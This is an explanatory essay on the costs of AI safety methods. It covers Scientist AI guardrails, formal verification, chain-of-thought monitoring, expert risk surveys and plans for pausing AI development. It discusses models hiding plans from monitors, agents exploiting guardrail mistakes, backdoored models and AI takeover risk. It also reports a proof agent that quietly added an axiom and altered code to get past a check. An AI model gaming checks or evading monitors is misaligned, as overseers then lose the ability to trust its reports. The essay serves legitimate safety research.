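The argument about *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly push the predictor towards the dangerous ones. The predictor might still favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small and propose experiments to test their assumptions, but there are no measurements yet to replace invented figures like the ones above.

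They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictor towards harm, and that an ideal predictor with this data would recognise the relevant dangers. They describe what the labelling program must achieve but don't specify an algorithm for it. The safety case addresses hidden goals inside the predictor, which ordinary testing is worst at finding. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, trick questions, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

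Most customers want agents, but the published argument does not cover agents built on the predictor. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how he hopes to extend the argument to them. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action.

An agent trained separately might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio would therefore train both as one neural network and keep the agent from optimising its actions where the guardrail is unsure. He says similar mathematics can give this agent the same kind of guarantee, but he expects the work to take years.

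### What Scientist AI would cost

Bengio's estimates in the interview differ greatly between versions of the design.

| Version | Main cost | Mathematical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail as capable as the agent it checks | Roughly twice the computing power, since the developer builds two models | For the predictor only, and only if trained from scratch |
| Existing model retrained with the new objective | Much less than training from scratch | None |
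| Full-scale model trained from scratch | Billions of dollars to build the first one | Yes, if the assumptions hold |

Doubling the computing power is a tax of 100%, while OpenAI estimates a tax of about 20% for monitoring its own models. Bengio thinks the guardrail could be smaller than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. He doesn't expect a Scientist AI that replaces an ordinary model to cost significantly more to train, since it would use the same kinds of neural network and much the same data. If he is right, most of the cost is discovery cost, as with the hypothetical Method X, which was expensive to find but cheap to run.

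At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. Bengio thought this would pay for a proof of concept, after which companies or governments would have to fund a full-scale model.

One objection is that Scientist AI may come too late. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, worried that the leading companies were moving too fast even to consider good experimental results. He also described why many safety researchers prefer to improve existing methods. If those improvements could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would remove four times as much risk as a new design that eliminated the last 10%. That comparison assumes the improvements work that well. If they cut the risk only to 40%, they would remove 10 percentage points and leave 40 for the new design to address.

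Bengio wants people to try both and considers even a 1% risk unacceptable. He plans to release a guardrail first because companies could add it to their existing systems, which would reduce some of the risk while LawZero works on agents.

Bengio also thinks Scientist AI may be more capable than ordinary models. It would have to reason through explicit statements with consistent probabilities, and it would learn about causes, which often stay the same when circumstances change. If it is more capable, the tax would be negative and companies would adopt the design voluntarily. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably have invested in it already. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to what they already do.

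A better reason for doubt is that Scientist AI rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its effects on the world. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 suggests that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress in AI. In place of such rewards, Bengio would train the predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next. The biggest uncertainty about the design's running cost is probably whether this works as well as reinforcement learning.

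LawZero plans to train small models in both ways on the same data and compare them. It also plans to retrain existing models, but any drop in their scores will be hard to interpret. Bengio says that most of the open models LawZero has tried score worse on standard tests after a little extra training on anything, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to those tests.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But an accurate system can be less useful if it often declines to answer. The predictor should be less certain where it has little evidence, which may lead the guardrail to block more requests. This could reduce usefulness most in areas such as politics and psychology, where the data contain many opinions and few established facts.

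### Proofs about what a system can do

Bengio's guardrail estimates harm described in ordinary language, while a stricter approach defines harm in a formula. In 2024, researchers including Bengio gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs with three parts. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions will meet the specification.

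Suppose an AI system chooses how much of a drug a hospital patient receives every four hours. The world model assumes that the patient's body removes half of the drug between doses. If *x* is the level after one dose and *d* is the size of the next dose, the new level is

*x*/2 + *d*.

The specification requires the level never to exceed 20 units. The designers propose to block any dose above 10 and use the verifier to check that this is enough. If the level is at most 20 now, at most 10 units will remain when the next dose is due. That dose adds at most 10, so a patient who starts within the limit stays within it.

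This proof, the easiest part of the work, holds even if the AI's goal is to harm the patient, so nobody has to find out what its goal is. That appeals strongly to people who worry about hidden failure.

The body of a patient with kidney disease might remove only a quarter of the drug between doses. A level of 20 would then fall only to 15 before the next dose of 10 raised it to 25. Repeated doses would push it towards 40. The proof is still valid, but the world model is wrong for this patient, and correcting it requires medical research.

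The specification needs work too. A level of 20 may be dangerous for somebody who takes another medicine, and an AI that never gives the drug meets the specification. The world model also leaves out people, so the proof wouldn't cover what happens if the AI persuaded a nurse to give an extra dose.

Harm is nearly quantifiable in this example, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that defining it formally is "essentially impossible" where humans and society are involved. He therefore relies on probabilities assigned to statements in ordinary language, which gives up certainty but covers a much wider range of harms.

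### What it took to verify seL4

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. A kernel is the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart.

| Part of the project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel code in the language C | 8,700 lines, of which 7,500 were verified |
| Assembly code, not verified | 600 lines |
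| Proof | About 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| General tools and methods for the proof | 9 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years.

Most of this work would not have to be repeated. The team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years the next time, including 6 for the proof. That is about twice its estimate for an ordinary kernel of the same size with no such assurance. The verified design was also only slightly slower. Passing a message took seL4 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned code on the same hardware, although the team had not yet verified seL4's fastest version of this operation.

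Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had found 16 defects in the code before verification began in earnest. Verification then found another 144. The finished proof shows that the C code meets its specification, provided the compiler, the hardware and the unverified code work correctly.

No comparable proof exists for the behaviour of a large language model, which has billions of learned parameters instead of a few thousand lines of code that people wrote for a known purpose. A verified kernel could help confine such a model, but it couldn't align it.

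### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

Writing proofs, which people did by hand for seL4, is the part of the work that AI has made much cheaper. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested whether language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with automated proof checking, but on only 44.2% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 26.8% in the proof language Lean.

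*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) then tested an AI prover on seL4 itself, and the prover proved 341 of 660 theorems, or about 52%. An earlier system had proved 27%, though on a different sample. By the middle of 2026, researchers no longer needed a specialised prover. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving a general coding agent a whole lemma (an intermediate step in a larger proof) and letting it write the proof by any method.

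Verifying a complete system is harder than proving separate theorems, because the problem must first be divided into parts. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They started with only an idea for the method and finished in 102 days. If both worked on it throughout, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for the seL4 proof.

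The two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, whereas the xv6 proof doesn't show that programs keep making progress. But the xv6 proof covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the compiled program, so it doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also use tools that didn't exist in 2009. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the agents.

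Still, a saving of that size is plausible. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of using coding agents to write verified security software, estimates that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40.

The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, compared with 27 for every verified line of seL4. Its length matters little to human reviewers, who don't have to read it because a proof checker examines every step. But length does affect computing time, and a slow check delays every later change.

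Proofs that are easy to produce might even make development faster overall. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a fleet of agents to design a computer chip in weeks, working evenings and weekends. Its author found verification essential to productivity because it made the agents' fast output usable. However, the author specializes in formal methods and doesn't claim that others would get the same results.

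### What cheap proofs leave to pay for

The seL4 team spent about 4 person-months on a precise specification and about 240 on the proof. If AI cut the proof effort by a factor of 30, the proof would take 8 person-months and the specification would still take 4, so the specification's share of the combined effort would rise from less than 2% to a third. Those 4 person-months would remain even if the proof took no effort. They also understate the work of specification, because the team made some 300 changes to the specification as a result of the proof.

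Kaashoek and Zeldovich's experience fits this. Their agents were good at proving clearly stated results but poor at choosing the concepts in which to state them. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. When they set a goal they did not yet fully understand, the agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to it. Each time, they solved the problem by discarding the work and stating the goal more precisely.

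One agent, stuck on a bug it hadn't noticed, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement the proof checker accepts without proof. So people don't need to read the proof, but they do need to know what it assumes and exactly what it proves.

For xv6, the main theorem guarantees that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of several listed errors. It doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything. The researchers confirmed separately that it does by running it. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a more serious gap, in which a defect survived a correct proof because nobody had specified the relevant property.

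World models can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on an official formal description of a type of processor and found an error in it. To check their model of the whole computer, they ran small test programs on an emulator, a simulated processor and a physical circuit board, then proved that the model allowed every result they observed.

Such models also need upkeep. According to *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), the developers of one tool for checking device drivers spent decades building and maintaining accurate models of the operating system. And computers are relatively easy to model, because people design them to follow written rules and can repeat a test as often as they like, which nobody can do with a country's politics.

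The xv6 project also shows that a proof of confinement can leave out what a program tells people. The kernel can run an unverified program in a sandbox, where the program can change only the files it has already been given access to. But the program can still print anything on the screen, including a fake operating system prompt. If the program were a persuasive AI, what it told people might be more dangerous than changes to files.

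### Reasoning that people can read

Developers don't need to write a formal specification if they only monitor a model for signs of trouble. Monitoring is easier if the model has to work through problems in readable text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 24 test environments to measure how well a second model, the monitor, could detect problems such as cheating or bias in a model's work. Monitors given the reasoning did far better than those given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

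OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra cost of running a model that is easier to monitor. A large model does more computing for each word it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. A developer can instead use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. The smaller model may be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total.

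Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 words, and one with 20 billion parameters needs 8,000. If computing power is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words, the smaller model needs 60% more. The developer could instead have used that extra computing power to let the large model reason for longer. Compared with that option, the tax is a loss of capability.

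OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. When it held the compute used for answering constant, it found that developers could generally make reasoning much easier to monitor for a small loss of capability. It tested capability only in mathematics, science and programming, and trained each model once. The comparison also leaves out the extra time users wait for an answer, which could matter more to them than the price.

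Some readability requires no extra spending. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and did not fall much afterwards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also finds that monitorability can improve as a by-product of reinforcement learning, but warns that training with longer texts may reduce this gain even when such training improves performance.

OpenAI aims to avoid training strongly on a model's reasoning so that the reasoning stays informative. A model penalised for writing down a bad plan might simply stop writing it down. Avoiding this training means giving up a convenient way to improve how models think.

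The larger loss may come later. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing number of methods for neuralese, the efficient but unreadable form of reasoning that Microsoft might have to give up. A developer loses little by avoiding neuralese as long as written reasoning works about as well. As neuralese improves, the developer gives up more by keeping its models readable, even if those models get no worse.

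The tax would fall if people learned to read the internal states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites an experiment in which researchers read the internal states of a model with a planted backdoor and detected misaligned reasoning even when the model's answers looked aligned. A planted fault is easier to detect than one that nobody expects, but the result suggests that safe reasoning does not have to be written in words.

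Readable reasoning also gives weaker assurance than a proof. OpenAI's monitors did very badly on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. A monitor can catch a plan that a model writes down, but it can't rule out a plan that the model didn't write down.

### Which costs could fall

AI has already greatly reduced the cost of writing proofs, which shows that the cost came mostly from immature methods. The initial expense of Scientist AI may also fall. Somebody has to build the labelling program and train the first large model, but later developers could reuse the methods. A separate guardrail will always need some computing power, but the design doesn't require it to be as large as the system it checks.

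The alignment tax from requiring readable reasoning is harder to classify. If the most efficient way for a model to think is unreadable, a developer who requires readable text must give up some efficiency. But people need a reliable way to know what a model is thinking, and text is only the best way they have now.

Specifications and world models look like the most lasting expense. AI can draft them and look for mistakes, but people still have to decide which outcomes are acceptable and keep checking the model as the world changes. These costs depend more on the task than on the difficulty of alignment. Whether its AI was easy or impossible to align, the hospital would need to know how kidney disease affects the drug.

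These costs are lower for narrow tasks, which supports using expensive systems only where mistakes could be catastrophic. However, some of the most dangerous tasks are also among the hardest to specify. A verifier can check a drug dose against a limit of 20 units, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent limit for an AI system designing its successor.

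## Expert forecasts and plans for different levels of difficulty

Whether anyone will need such demanding designs depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Nobody can measure that in advance, so governments and funders have to rely on expert judgement. AI researchers have given their judgements in surveys, and a few have written detailed plans in case alignment is hard.

### What the surveys ask

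In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They showed some of the researchers a description of the alignment problem and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. More than half of those asked said it was harder or much harder.

That ranks alignment against other problems but doesn't measure how much research would be enough, since a problem could be harder than most and still take only three years to solve.

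The best-known question in the survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high figures. These answers depend on more than how hard researchers think alignment is. One researcher might say 5% because alignment looks easy, and another because governments will probably slow AI down until somebody has solved it.

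The answers also depend on who replies. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their mean was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so many were probably worried already. The 2023 survey may have a milder form of the same problem, since Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers and only about 14% took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports criticism of the survey's wording.

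Researchers can look much less worried when they are asked a different question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as a concern, though a larger share mentioned the control or alignment of future AI. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) than existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation.

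More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This comes closer to the question of cost, since delaying development costs money. But a researcher could support a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks without having a strong view about alignment.

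None of these questions separates the difficulty of finding a method from the cost of using it. "Much harder" could be the answer of someone who expects a twenty-year search for a cheap method or of someone who expects safe systems to stay expensive forever. A more useful survey would ask how many years of research an adequate method needs, how much it would then add to the cost of each system, and whether developers would use it if no law required them to.

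In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt has made separate estimates for different amounts of time and effort. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes what people could do with different levels of political will to prevent an AI takeover. It also includes a Plan E, for a world where almost nobody tries to prevent a takeover.

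| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this provides for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of its computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The technical problem is the same in both cases, so the estimates imply that more effort reduces the risk. Whether Plan A counts as a solution depends on how much risk is acceptable. It would meet a limit of 10%, but none of the plans would meet a limit of 1%.

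The same two figures could also describe a problem that researchers either solve or fail to solve. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is so easy that even Plan E succeeds, a 7% chance that it is so hard that even Plan A's ten years of careful work would fail, and a 68% chance that its difficulty lies in between. At each level of difficulty, a given plan either works or doesn't, but the overall risk is still 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. More effort lowers the risk because it is enough at more levels of difficulty. A government that doesn't know how hard alignment is therefore has reason to treat safety as a matter of degree, whether or not the problem is all-or-nothing.

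Time doesn't account for the whole difference of 68 percentage points. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and better security. The figures are also one researcher's well-informed judgement.

Plan A has a much lower risk, but after accounting for how likely each plan is, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. This focus affects which alignment methods are worth having. A method that adds three years to development would fit easily into Plan A, but a company with a six-month lead could not use it without falling far behind. Such a company could still use a method that takes a month and doubles its computing costs.

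### A ten-year slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the most ambitious option. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, explained the deal to 80,000 Hours. Both countries would ban the rapid progress that happens when AI systems automate AI research. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customer conversations would stay private. This would let other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors want because they fear a monopoly on advanced AI.

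The deal also needs safeguards in case it collapses. The world's computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the two countries started racing again, they would race faster than before. The proposal is therefore for each side to be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. One suggestion is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

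Checking compliance would cost little. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres too large to hide easily, and verification hardware would add an estimated 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Nearly all of the plan's expense is delay cost, because everybody would have to wait ten years longer for whatever superintelligence could provide. During the wait, in the scenario, AI systems that match the best human experts make the economy roughly double in size every year, though by the late 2030s only 8% of Americans have jobs.

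Development pauses at that level in the mid-2030s. Companies first use AI systems to monitor one another, then try to make expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, even if they can't guarantee this in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, and eventually help develop designs that people can understand thoroughly or prove safe. In this plan, the most demanding designs come last, when there is plenty of cheap, skilled labour to build them. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause continues.

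The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His figure is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but Greenblatt was estimating only the risk of AI takeover. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

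Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without the deal and 15% with it. A 5–20% chance of the deal happening then reduces the overall risk by about 2 to 7 percentage points. That is a very large benefit for a single policy, but most of the risk remains. Even people who think Plan A is best therefore need a plan for the more likely case in which it doesn't happen.

### After somebody finds a solution

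The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* covers one of these cases, Plan C, which provides much less time than Plan A. Under Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one month to a year and is willing to give up most of that lead for safety. The company keeps developing its models until they are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, then pauses to make them trustworthy. If this works, it lets them manage further development.

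At that point the alignment tax still matters a great deal, even though the company has solved the problem everybody called hard. If the tax is low, the company can give its method to its competitors, who have little reason to refuse it. The world then has many advanced AI systems, all aligned. If the tax is high, competitors who are racing hard will ignore the method, and one of them will probably lose control of its AI.

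The company then has to stop its competitors or stay ahead of them. It could ask governments to require everyone to use the expensive method or to bar other companies from building such systems. The roadmap also lists sabotage as an option, but this would be hard to distinguish from an attempt to seize power. Staying ahead is difficult because the leader is the one using the expensive method.

The size of the tax affects how long a leading company can stay ahead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its safety method slows its progress by 20%. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so its rivals catch up after 30 months. If the method halves its speed, they catch up after 12 months, or after four if the lead was two months to begin with. A company might do something decisive in 30 months, such as persuading governments to act, but probably not in four.

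So the difficulty of alignment determines whether a company reaches this fork in time, and how much its method costs to run determines which route it can take. If the problem is hard but the solution is cheap, the company can take the easier route.

The roadmap also considers a company that stops and lets others overtake it. This company could put all its resources into safety research and give away the results. Stopping might also convince governments that the danger was real. But rivals would still have to use the company's research, so this option also works best with a cheap method. The roadmap considers this option unlikely because chief executives will want to stay ahead.

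### Stopping for longer

Some researchers think alignment is too hard to solve during a ten-year slowdown. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. They have drafted the full text of a treaty.

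The main rule limits how much calculation anyone may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. To keep secret projects small, the treaty would also ban anyone from having more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside monitored buildings. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

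A limit on computing power becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms make AI more capable with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research into AI algorithms, drawing on countries' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that authoritarian governments might abuse some of the powers the treaty creates. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse. They note that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task,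 and they argue that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

The treaty differs from *AI 2040* mainly in when development stops. The treaty would stop it before AI could automate AI research, while *AI 2040* would continue to that level and then use the resulting systems to solve alignment. The choice depends largely on whether AIs that match human researchers could be trusted to help. If they could, stopping earlier would make the search for a solution much slower, but if not, continuing would produce the systems that people should fear.

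Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement had a similar disagreement. One thought the plan did too little to stop researchers from sharing ideas, which might let somebody run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules, but warned that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another reader thought people today might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted a long ban during which people would find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

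The AI Futures Project includes a complete shutdown, Plan S, among its alternatives, and one author said it might even be better than Plan A. A contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, suggested restricting the supply of computing power much more severely and letting algorithms improve. The contributor thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases.

In this debate, people who think alignment is harder generally want a more expensive policy: more time for research. But the length of the delay doesn't indicate how much the eventual method will cost to run. Thirty years of research might produce a method that costs as little to run as encryption.

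### How much delay is worth having

Waiting has a downside even if everybody waits together. Aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters, so each year of delay means some deaths that it could have prevented. Carlsmith estimates how much a year of delay has to improve safety to make up for those deaths.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at 0.1%. He assumes, generously, that safe superintelligence would eliminate both the deaths and this risk. For people alive today, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term survival of civilisation, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough.

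Greenblatt estimates that the risk falls by 68 points between Plan E and Plan A, an average of 6.8 points for each of the ten years, which is far above both thresholds. But the average could be misleading because the easiest work comes first. If 60 of those points came from the first three years, the other seven would contribute only about 1.1 points each. That is only slightly above the threshold for people alive today, and any further years might fall below it.

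This calculation depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how high it is. If alignment were so hard that a year of research barely helped, a long delay would be bad on balance for people alive today, even if the risk were 99%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used this reasoning to argue that a delay of more than a few years would rarely serve their interests. Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission, and that a delay of several years is probably worthwhile once they are included.

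For the same reason, Carlsmith is wary of very strict conditions for ending a pause. Some campaigners would wait for a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming scientific consensus. If the remaining risk were 1% and falling by 0.05 percentage points a year, waiting for a proof would not be worthwhile by either of his thresholds. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet.

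Carlsmith supports restraint but disagrees with people who want safety researchers to drop technical work and campaign for it almost exclusively. He thinks a pause is useful mainly for the research done during it. He also doubts that a ban could last for decades, since governments change and algorithms are hard to police, so technical progress has to be quick enough to use whatever time is available. International restraint could also do harm by concentrating power over AI in a few hands or giving authoritarian states an advantage.

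He most wants the option to slow down if the evidence gets worse, which he calls building the brakes. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, similarly asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

### The prospects for a mandate

Developers will probably use expensive methods only if a government requires them. In September 2026 the Trump administration didn't sound willing to do that. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We can't pause," on the grounds that China wouldn't.

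Researchers disagree about how much the United States would lose by acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Kokotajlo is more hopeful because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Carlsmith is also more optimistic about national regulation than about treaties. He thinks companies should have to present a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that proceeding without independent approval should be illegal.

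A law requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model would create a delay cost. Making developers liable for harm to other people would add a cost that buyers seldom impose. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would be a form of capability restraint.

Any of these laws could come too late. If one didn't take effect for 18 months, the delay would be longer than the whole lead the roadmap gives its responsible company.

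A regulator that can block unsafe models could in effect force developers to use an expensive method, if someone has developed one. If nobody has, the regulator can only block unsafe models or allow them.

Political will could also change quickly. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before AI caused a disaster on the scale they were asked about. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

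### Choosing between cheap and costly methods

A simple model can help a funder decide which kind of alignment research to support. Let *p* be the chance that a cheap, adequate solution exists. If it does, suppose developers have an 80% chance of adopting it. If it doesn't, an expensive method is needed, and *q* is the chance that governments make developers use it. Suppose also that an extra research team would raise the chance of finding either kind of method by the same amount, *g*.

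The extra team's contribution is then

cheap methods: *g* × 0.8 × *p*

costly methods: *g* × *q* × (1 − *p*)

The second is larger when

*q* > 0.8*p*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance that a cheap solution exists (*p*) | Chance of a mandate needed to favour costly methods (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | Above 9% |
| 20% | Above 20% |
| 40% | Above 53% |
| 50% | Above 80% |
| 60% | Impossible |

At 60% the formula gives 1.2, which is too high to be a probability. Somebody who thinks a cheap solution probably exists should therefore fund the search for it, even if a mandate is certain. Doubting that a cheap solution exists isn't enough to justify funding expensive methods instead, because an expensive method doesn't help if nobody uses it. *AI 2040* gives its own plan a 5–20% chance. If we use that range for *q*, expensive methods are the better choice only if *p* is below 6% (when *q* is 5%) or below 20% (when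 *q* is 20%). A national law might be more likely than a treaty with China, in which case *q* would be higher.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that both kinds of research gain equally from another team. Commercial developers already have good reasons to look for cheap methods, so an extra team might achieve more by working on costly ones. If it were three times as productive on costly methods, the threshold at *p* = 40% would fall from 53% to 18%.

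A funder with many teams also shouldn't put them all on cheap methods or all on costly ones, because each new team usually adds less than the one before. Suppose *p* is 20% and *q* is 10%, so that cheap methods are worth twice as much by the formula (0.16 against 0.08). If the gains from each kind of method grow with the square root of the number of teams, the best division puts four-fifths of the teams on cheap methods and one-fifth on costly ones.

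The model also treats *p* and *q* as fixed, although research can change both. A working demonstration of an expensive method would make a mandate easier to pass, since legislators could see what they were requiring. Further work might then make the method inexpensive, as happened with computer-checked proofs. Some developers would use an expensive method internally without any law, but the model omits the benefit of this. It also omits the benefit of methods that reduce the risk without eliminating it, although most of the difference between Greenblatt's plans comes from reducing the risk.

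The possibility of hidden failure weakens the case for cheap methods. Developers might adopt a cheap method that only looks adequate, and then see no need for a mandate. Search teams could make this more likely by producing more methods that pass the available tests. Part of the money for cheap methods should therefore go to people who try to break them.

A cheap solution helps a company only if somebody finds it before the company needs it. A mandate that delayed the dangerous systems could allow time to find it, so people who expect a cheap solution also have a reason to want a mandate.
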